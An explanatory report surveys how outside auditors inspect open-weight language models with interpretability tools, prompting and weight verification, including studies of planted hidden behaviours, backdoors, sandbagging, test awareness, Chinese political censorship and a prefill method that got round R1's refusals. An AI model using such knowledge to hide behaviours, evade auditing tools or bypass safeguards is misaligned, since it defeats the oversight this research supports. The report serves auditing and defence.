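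Two choices favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An outside auditor would not know which layer to choose and might have to pay for several NLAs. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then used the same rules for all runs.

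An auditor can make up for a low success rate by repeating the investigation. If each run had a 12–15% chance of success, ten independent runs would have a 72–80% chance of producing at least one correct report. The auditor would still have to tell correct reports from wrong ones, but checking a specific claim is easier than thinking of it.

Training data remained very useful. Investigators who could search only the first-stage text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA gave them no further benefit. Investigators who could search data from both stages did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from the later training and searched there first.

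Outsiders cannot download Claude Haiku 3.5, but Anthropic released an open-source replication of the planted model in December 2025, so they can run the game with their own investigators and tools.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a model from before and after some further training can look directly at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this without a dictionary. They run both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each. For each of the five positions, they calculate

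δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h_after and h_before are the activations of the two versions on the same token. They then turn δ into a list of related tokens, and also steer the later version with it to see what it writes.

One of their models was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The token list for δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a coffee for cat lovers.

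Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 investigators results based on activation differences for 33 planted models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After sending at most five prompts to both versions of each model, the investigators identified the general nature of the training for 91% of the planted models. Investigators without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The standard was fairly low. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, naming the subject was enough. When investigators had to give specific details, the success rates were 30% with the activation differences and 1% without them.

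Recording the differences means running both versions of the model on only 50,000 tokens from the 10,000 texts. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this costs about a cent of GPU time by the earlier formula. Steering and the investigator's own work cost more.

The choice of investigator mattered less than access to the activation differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, and access helped a weaker investigator even more. This fits the idea that a capable investigator can partly make up for a missing tool by asking better questions, though the comparison covers few investigators.

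Shone and Dunlap, who argue for reading neurons directly, compare the two versions one neuron at a time. They tested models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They also tested models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, and models that picked up a preference from apparently unrelated data. Comparing neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Backdoors are a particularly useful test case because an auditor who only asks questions is unlikely to hit on the trigger.

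Shone and Dunlap also found that the further training reused functions that neurons already had. If this holds widely, an auditor could label the neurons of the original model once and use the labels for many adapted versions.

To make these comparisons, the auditor needs a suitable earlier version of the model. If a start-up has adapted Qwen3-8B, the auditor can compare the result with Alibaba's release. To study what Alibaba did in chat training, the auditor can use the base model as the earlier version. Minder and colleagues tried a harder comparison, between a chat model with a planted behaviour and the base model from before chat training. Investigators still did about as well as before on ten such models. But a slant from the model's initial training would be in both versions, so subtracting one from the other could hide it.

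Anthropic's introspection adapters, announced in April 2026, train a model to report behaviours it learned during further training, without separate readings of its activations. They also work on models trained very differently from the ones used to develop them.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues treat their success as a warning about planted models, because they suspect that the readable traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts slightly better by representing baking even in unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. The planted models then did worse on the texts used to plant the behaviour, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

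More varied training data mostly removes the traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as planted ones, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade given for naming the subject. The added texts also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the planted facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would find by comparing a company's base and chat models.

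The results may also explain part of the pattern in AuditBench. White-box tools helped most with models trained on documents about a single behaviour, the kind of training that Minder and colleagues found easy to detect, and helped little or not at all with the other models, half of whose training conversations were ordinary. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the tools were picking up artificial traces. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely.

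In another respect, planted behaviours may be harder to find than many real ones. The AuditBench models were trained specifically to deny what they do, while many real problems are visible in a model's answers. NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant by asking it questions. For a slant like that, an auditor needs white-box tools more to work out where the behaviour comes from than to discover it.

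Some hidden properties arise without anyone planting them as a test. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some worked much like a backdoor. A model with hidden knowledge fails an exam on cybersecurity, so a regulator relying on it could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

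In another example, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often detected that it was being tested without writing this in its answer. Anthropic found such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody had planted this awareness, so there was no known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measurement changed as expected under different conditions. The measurement rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

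These checks support the direction of the measurement but not the exact percentages. In one test, where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA detected this awareness less often than reading the answers did, because the researchers applied it to only 50 randomly chosen tokens in each answer.

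## What have outside inspections of released models found?

Outside inspectors have no list of a released model's hidden behaviours to check their findings against, so they have mostly studied behaviour they can verify from other sources. They can do this with political censorship in Chinese models because historians and journalists have documented the censored facts. Inspectors have found directions inside several models that strengthen or weaken censorship, and a mechanism in an American model for refusing copyright requests. But prompting alone had already revealed most of this behaviour, and it often produced truthful answers at least as well as changing activations did.

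### Starting the model's reasoning for it

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, Can Rager, an independent researcher, and David Bau of Northeastern University described a way round its censorship in *Auditing AI Bias* (2025). R1 normally deflected questions about Tiananmen Square and offered to chat about mathematics or coding instead. But it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when Rager and Bau prefilled the start of that reasoning with "I know this", it described the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the use of military force.

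With a different opening, R1 listed subjects it should avoid. The English list included the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. The Chinese list was more general and began with any misconduct by the Chinese government. Rager and Bau had not suggested these subjects, but they had written in the opening that the model had learned not to discuss sensitive topics. They caution that they do not fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour.

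R1 may have been repeating descriptions of Chinese censorship from its training data. Casademunt and colleagues later gave R1 a text about a "censored Chinese AI system" to continue, and it often added more examples of questions such a system would evade. R1 has evidently learned which subjects China censors, so its list is weak evidence of a rule that R1 itself follows.

Rager and Bau also warn that publishing methods like theirs could let a developer train its next model to resist the method without changing the underlying behaviour.

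### Comparing models from different companies

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences in activations between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

They first had to match the two models' activations, because the models split text into tokens differently. One model might treat "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Their software groups tokens until each model's group covers the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each group. It failed on fewer than 1% of sample texts.

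The crosscoder then rebuilds both models' activations. If h_A and h_B are activations from the two models for the same piece of text, and the fixed offsets are left out, then

h_A ≈ D_A z_A + S z

h_B ≈ D_B z_B + S′ z

The coefficients z belong to the shared features and are the same for both models, but each model has its own directions for those features, S and S′. The coefficients z_A belong to features used only to rebuild model A, and z_B to features used only to rebuild model B. Training minimises the sum of the two models' squared errors. In an ordinary crosscoder, every feature can serve both models, and training favours features that do because they reduce both errors. Reserving features for one model removes this pressure. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched activations from the middle layers,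 half from web pages and half from chat logs.

To check whether the shared features matched across the two models, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its user and used those features to translate it into Qwen's activations. The translated direction made Qwen similarly sycophantic.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled the features and flagged those that might concern harmful or worrying behaviour.

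| Reserved features | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| In total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active, with an accurate label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Political features with a clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

Training the crosscoder required no examples of political bias, but the search through its features was less neutral. Claude was told to flag censorship, among other things, and Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find ideological features because of a later study by Rager, Bau and others on forbidden topics in language models.

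### What steering showed

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the main Qwen feature on 30 questions about subjects such as Tibet, press freedom and Falun Gong. They steered the model with it at various strengths, and Claude rated each answer from 1, for open discussion, to 5, for obvious propaganda. The ratings rose and fell with the feature's strength, while the answers stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect in Llama. When they strengthened the feature on questions about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

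The name "CCP alignment" comes from these effects. Claude's label, based on the passages that activate the feature, mentions human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists in China. The feature therefore responds to a sensitive subject and, when strengthened, pushes answers towards the official position, but it need not represent loyalty to the Party. Three narrower Qwen features, for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending, also produced official positions when strengthened, though weakening them had no clear effect.

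Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright. Weakening it made the model attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it mostly invented them. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this difference between the models, which makes it their best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. An auditor could have confirmed the difference by asking both models for song lyrics, but only after thinking to test for it.

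The DeepSeek model also had a CCP alignment feature. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours in different models, but the evidence is weaker because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 and may have inherited the feature.

### False leads, repeatability and cost

Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The flagged ones were mainly about violence, hacking, sexual content and other general safety concerns, and many closely matched one of the other model's reserved features. Both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways.

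The researchers also scored how exclusive each feature was. They used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude compare the results. A random sample of features with the top score included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django. Llama can discuss leap years too, so a feature scored as exclusive to Qwen often reflects only a difference in how the two models represent the same thing. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge this and recommend using the method for a first screening, then testing every lead by other means.

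The researchers repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different numbers of reserved features and different random starting values. The CCP alignment feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, the Hong Kong feature in two, and a feature for the origins of COVID-19 in only one. Even the CCP alignment result depends on fairly loose matching. In one run the matching feature concerned authoritarian governments in general, and in another it concerned the governments of China and North Korea.

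Collecting the activations took three H100 GPUs about a day for each pair of models, and each crosscoder took one GPU another day. At $2 per GPU-hour, these steps cost about $144 and $48. Labelling and checking the features took about 500,000 requests to Claude per comparison. At 0.9 cents each, the earlier estimate for a label from Kimi K3, those requests would cost $4,500, more than twenty times the cost of the GPU time.

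Claude, which competes with the inspected models, labelled the features, selected the ones that deserved attention and rated how propagandistic the answers were. This adds to the concern about the researchers' ties to Anthropic. Anthropic says it picked the four models because they suited a test of the method. An outside team could repeat the labelling and scoring with an open-weight model.

### Recognising a subject and deciding how to respond

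In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, independent researcher Frank (2026) examined nine open-weight models from five companies, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Frank separates two tasks that a censoring model must perform: detecting that a subject is sensitive, and selecting a response, such as a refusal, a slanted answer or the facts.

Linear probes identified sensitive questions with 100% accuracy in every model, but they also perfectly separated food questions from technology questions, and even separated questions that Frank had labelled at random. With 48 questions and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can fit any division. A fairer test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and test it on a sixth. Accuracy on this test ranged from 92% to 100% across the models, compared with about 50% for random labels.

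Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 98%, as high as Qwen3-8B, although it shows far less pro-government slant. Finding that a model recognises a sensitive subject therefore does not show that the model censors it.

Frank next tried to remove the recognition and see whether the response changed. If v is the average difference between activations on sensitive and ordinary questions, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

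h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Frank concludes that the intervention removes censorship in all four models tested and produces accurate answers in three. But in the published counts, which cover 32 answers from before the intervention and 32 from after it, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell only from 6 to 4.

The exception was Qwen3-8B, which stopped refusing but got the facts wrong. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank's explanation is that in this model the direction also carries knowledge of the events. But Jiralerspong and Bricken got more truthful answers from the same model by weakening their feature.

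The strength of the intervention may be part of the reason. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, and refusals disappeared at 8. That value reverses the activation's component along v and makes it seven times as large. The crosscoder feature may also be a narrower target, so that changing it disturbs fewer of the facts. Whatever the cause, an auditor who had tried only Frank's method could have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-8B lacks information about what happened in 1989.

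Frank also copied Qwen's direction into GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It had no effect, and Frank infers that each company's model learns its own representation of political sensitivity. The experiment cannot show this, because separately trained models use different coordinates for their activations, so a direction copied without translation would probably fail even if both models represented the idea in the same way.

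The most important result for auditors came from reading the models' answers. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but got the highest possible score for following the official line. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. The exact score is uncertain because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned it. On a related task, Gemini classed 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them.

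Frank's wider survey of 46 models also shows that a small test can mislead. With eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching questions about Western countries. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points.

### Whether prompting does as well

Casademunt and colleagues compared prompting with internal methods. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain. They tried to get two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to state those facts.

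Three methods worked best. One dropped the conversation format and had the model continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Another placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real one. The third trained the model further on general examples of honesty, which requires access to the weights but no interpretation of activations. Over ten attempts at each question, this training raised the share of facts that appeared in the smaller model's answers from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. Steering the model towards truthfulness helped less than these three methods.

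These methods may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with ordinary conversation and further training on ordinary chat also helped. Having the model write the user's next message made the answers less honest here, although it worked well on planted behaviours.

The researchers also trained an SAE and looked for features that revealed suppressed facts. Most features merely reflected the words in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that the SAE helped. They deliberately made the test stricter than a working auditor would have any reason to. When labelling the features, they excluded words related to China so that the SAE could not serve as a search tool for its training text.

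Internal methods did better at spotting false answers. A probe trained on simple statements, with instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate, could tell many true answers about censored subjects from false ones. On the smaller model, the probe was nearly as accurate as asking the model whether its own answer, presented as another model's, was correct, but asking worked better on the larger model. The probe takes almost no compute to run, which helps an auditor with millions of answers to check.

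The ranking partly reflects the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answers falsely over ones it always refuses. They expect that removing the model's general refusal direction would easily beat the other methods on questions it always refuses. They tried the two best prompting methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, and both made the answers much more truthful. They did not compare prompting with steering or further training on these models because the models were too large.

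Simple methods also do well at finding differences between models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods, using two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed and then summarised the recurring patterns. In the other, a separate reader model processed the answers, and its SAE showed which features were more common in one model's answers. The two methods predicted differences in new answers about equally well. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method found more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters.

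This result is evidence against using SAEs to read answers, but it does not test access to the audited models' internals, because the SAE was applied to the model reading the answers. Both methods missed one planted behaviour, a hidden assumption that the user is female, because it never appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have revealed it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the simple method finds the same differences between Llama and Qwen as the crosscoder did. The result would probably depend on the prompts, because comparing answers can reveal censorship or copyright refusals only if some prompts touch on those subjects. The crosscoder processes existing text about those subjects, so it can detect a difference before anyone has thought to ask about it. This is the clearest advantage of internal access in these studies, though the copyright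 feature is the only good example so far.

### Government tests

Governments have examined several Chinese open-weight models, and their published results come from giving the models questions and tasks. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported results on eight capability benchmarks and the censorship scores described earlier. In 2026, NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

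CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included a test of political narratives. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models. The evaluators ran the weights themselves, so they could rule out the company's online filters as the cause without using interpretability tools.

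The choice of language also helps explain why findings about Kimi seem to disagree. Casademunt and colleagues asked their questions in English and found Kimi fairly honest, with only some signs of censorship. NIST gave Kimi K2 Thinking a high censorship score for its answers in Chinese, where it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model NIST had tested.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It also developed attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, scoring 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model.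 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

None of these published results uses activations, although either institute may have done internal work it has not published. Reading activations would help them most in checking the low scores. A low score is evidence of low capability only if the model performed as well as it could, and in the earlier experiments, questioning alone was not enough to identify models trained to underperform.

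## What can an inspection of the weights not settle?

Even perfect tools would show an auditor only what a published set of weights does with the text the auditor chooses. They would not show what a company's service adds to the model, what later training changed in a derived version, how the developer made the weights, or how a closed model works. Finding nothing suspicious would also prove little about rare behaviour.

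### The service around the model

Chinese chat services block many sensitive conversations with software that is separate from the model. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 questions to five services in March 2025, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, and found filters acting on the user's question, after a web search, and on the model's answer. When they asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping but showed the user a content warning. DeepSeek's service blocked 28 of the 80 English questions at least once in five attempts. The openly released models lack these filters, so an auditor who ran only DeepSeek's weights would have seen none of those blocks.

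Some of the filters were also inconsistent. In 349 cases, a question triggered a service's output filter in at least one of five attempts, but only 29 of those cases triggered it in all five. DeepSeek's service answered 88% of the questions that passed its first filter when it did not search the web, and 22% when it did. The service determined when to search, so the two groups of questions may have differed. Inspecting the weights would not reveal either percentage.

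A company can also change a chatbot's behavior overnight without retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI attributed the problem to a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the text a company puts before every conversation, and not the language model. If that account is right, comparing the weights before and after the update would have shown no difference.

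### Which weights is a service running?

A service may run different weights from the published ones. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please voters (The Decoder, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone who downloaded Maverick to find out why it ranked so high would have inspected a different model from the one LMArena ranked.

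Companies other than the developer sell access to open-weight models under the same names. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025 and noted that providers may compress the weights differently, add their own safety software or limit the length of the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the answers of 31 such services with the output of Meta's original Llama weights, and 11 did not match.

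Open weights make this kind of check possible, because the auditor can calculate how likely the published model was to write a given answer. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this to detect a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. For each token of an answer, they run the published model and calculate the token's surprisal s, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They also calculate the surprisal H that the model would produce on average at that point, and its variance σ². The score for the whole answer is

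z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

If an answer has a total surprisal of 42, where the model would average 24 with a standard deviation of 5, its z-score is 3.6, which would be unusual for the published model. But an honest provider might have set a higher temperature, which makes every answer more random. The method therefore first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one test of 200 short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the method flagged a provider if more than seven scored above 3. Mei and colleagues set this limit by running the model themselves under a range of legitimate settings.

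An audit of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary services. In simulations where a different model wrote 10% of the answers, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it caught the previous Qwen release, running on the developer's own platform and writing long answers, at most 7% of the time, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers. A failed audit also doesn't prove that the weights differ. One provider that adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

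To determine what users of a service encounter, an auditor would need the system prompt, the filter rules, a record of changes to both, and proof of which weights are running. Mei and colleagues cite methods that can supply that proof if the provider cooperates.

### Models built from other models

Companies often train an open-weight model further or use its answers to train another model (distillation). An inspection of the original model does not show which of its behaviors remain afterward. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a student model for financial tasks. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence they existed. The student answered that evidence showed the Chinese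 state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gives more detail in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The student began as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two questions in a pair differed by 45 points on average. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

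The result may not hold for other ways of building on DeepSeek. The training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China, so several readers of Gorlla's post thought the outcome was obvious. Gorlla replied that the experiment was meant to test whether censorship could pass through unrelated data. Earlier research had found that this can happen. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes how a student can pick up a teacher's preferences or misaligned behaviour even after every trace of them has been filtered out of the data, provided that both started from the same base model. If the two start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. DeepSeek and gpt-oss do not share a base model, so this research predicts CTGT's result. A version of Qwen trained on another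 Qwen model's answers might well inherit its censorship. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student based on a model such as Qwen.

Developers can also deliberately remove censorship through further training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) mentions versions of R1 trained on factual answers to suppressed questions. These versions refused fewer political questions and kept R1's reasoning ability.

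*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a US order of October 2026 restricts DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement, but that it is unclear how the order applies to models fine-tuned from them or trained on their output. An auditor could examine such a model directly if its maker released the weights, and could compare it with the original if the maker also disclosed which model that was.

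### How the developer made the weights

Weights contain no record of the training that produced them, so an auditor cannot tell from them whether Qwen3-8B's "CCP alignment" feature comes from deliberate training or from a slant in the text that Alibaba collected. The training data would help settle this, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

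Even a developer that publishes its data and code cannot easily prove that it used them to train the model. Someone who repeats the training run gets slightly different weights and cannot tell whether rounding or undisclosed data caused the difference. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total, and different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

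*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run designed to remove this doubt. The company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Its software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of processor, and a single starting number determines the order of the training text. Gensyn released the full dataset, the code, a copy of the model from every 100th training step, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's state, and practically any change to the model would alter it. An outsider can check a step by replaying it on an ordinary computer and comparing the hashes, which must match exactly.

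| What the developer releases | Examples | What an outsider can check about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen, Kimi | Only guesses based on the finished model |
| Weights, data and recipe | Olmo, Apertus | What the declared data contain, and whether they produce a similar model |
| All of these, with exact replay | OPEN-1B | Whether each replayed step used the declared data and code |

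A matching step shows that nobody slipped other data into it. But training took 48 H100 GPUs almost 28 days, so checking the whole run would take roughly 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 at $2 an hour. Checking a sample is cheaper but could miss a backdoor, which Donaghy and colleagues say can take only a few training examples. If Gensyn had altered one of the 80,957 steps, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of them would have a 1% chance of catching it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to share the work.

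OPEN-1B is also a base model, so it does not show how to verify the chat training in which a company might add refusals. The exact arithmetic made training take about five times as long as it would have with standard software, and Gensyn's library for it is proprietary. A verified history lets an auditor trace a slant to particular documents, but it does not make a model unbiased, and the developer's reasons for choosing those documents would appear, if anywhere, in internal records.

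### From open models to closed ones

The most capable models are closed. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed, the next four were open, and open models trailed by about four months. A regulator might hope to learn about closed models by studying open ones.

There is reason to expect some similarity between language models, since nearly all are transformers trained first to predict text and then to converse. Some features also recur across models. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a direction for flattery from Llama into Qwen, where it had the same effect. Many of the same methods work on open and closed models too. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work on both Claude and open models.

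Two models can share a feature and still behave differently. In Frank's experiments, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini recognised politically sensitive Chinese subjects as reliably as Qwen3-8B did but showed far less pro-government slant. Training differs between companies, and closed developers keep much of theirs secret. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models from six companies to write political criticism concerning ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, but the rates varied so widely between models that inspecting one would have been a poor way to predict the others.

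Differences in size and design could widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Researchers have tested most of the low-cost tools on models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, while the sizes of the leading closed models are mostly secret. Kimi K3 already departs from the usual residual stream, and a closed model could have a design that outsiders have never seen. The strongest models may also do things that weaker ones cannot, such as solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

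Findings from open models are therefore most useful as ideas for testing closed ones. For instance, the feature for copyright refusals in gpt-oss-20b gives an auditor a reason to ask OpenAI's closed models for song lyrics. If they refuse, the behaviour is the same, but the auditor would need access to their activations to learn whether the mechanism is too. The developer could grant this access without handing over the weights by running the auditor's code on its own computers.

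### When an inspection finds nothing

A behaviour can depend entirely on the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, because the model uses the whole activation. If a direction makes up a tenth of the activation's variance on one token in a million, missing it completely lowers the dictionary's explained variance by only one ten-millionth. Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error could spread a rare behaviour over several features that each look ordinary. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, found no evidence that an SAE helped to reveal the facts that Qwen3 suppresses, although the model had learned them.

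The auditor's choice of text also limits the search. Donaghy and colleagues point out that some biases are hard or impossible to detect until someone examines the subject they concern. If a behaviour occurs at random with probability p, the chance of missing it in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 10,000 clean conversations, an auditor can be fairly confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one in 3,300 conversations. It could still occur 300 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. The calculation doesn't apply to a backdoor, because no number of ordinary conversations will contain its trigger.

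Tests with planted behaviours give a rough idea of how much a clean result should reassure. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, investigators found the behaviour in 22% of runs on average. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something, and that real problems are as hard to find as these. One unsuccessful run should lower that estimate only to about 8%:

0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) = 0.08

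If the tool found such behaviours 90% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate to about 1%. Developers could also train models to avoid detection by publicly known tools, which would make a negative result even weaker evidence.

More access can strengthen a negative finding but cannot make it conclusive. With the training data, the auditor could search for rare subjects and test them directly. The auditor could also learn what users ask from the service's logs, and might find problems they had not considered in the developer's own test results. With only the weights, an auditor can still plant a behaviour similar to the one they searched for in a copy of the model and report how often the same tools find it.

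## What do laws and policy proposals assume about outside access?

Lawmakers have mostly had closed models in mind. Their rules cover how outsiders get access to what the developer holds, and they treat a model with published weights as already open to inspection. Anyone can download such a model, but it is less clear who should inspect it for the public, which tools they should use, and how far officials could rely on a finding from its activations when making decisions.

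### The argument for white-box audits

When Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits in 2024, outside evaluators of the leading models could usually do little more than send questions and read answers. They had to guess how a model would respond to inputs they hadn't tried and what caused any failure.

Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and so find prompts that defeat the safeguards much faster than by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return, or use interpretability tools to look for causes. Later experiments give more support to further training than to interpretability. Training on general examples of honesty brought back many of the facts that Qwen3 suppresses, while dictionaries barely helped the investigators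 in AuditBench. A legal right to the weights would therefore be useful even if dictionaries never helped with an audit.

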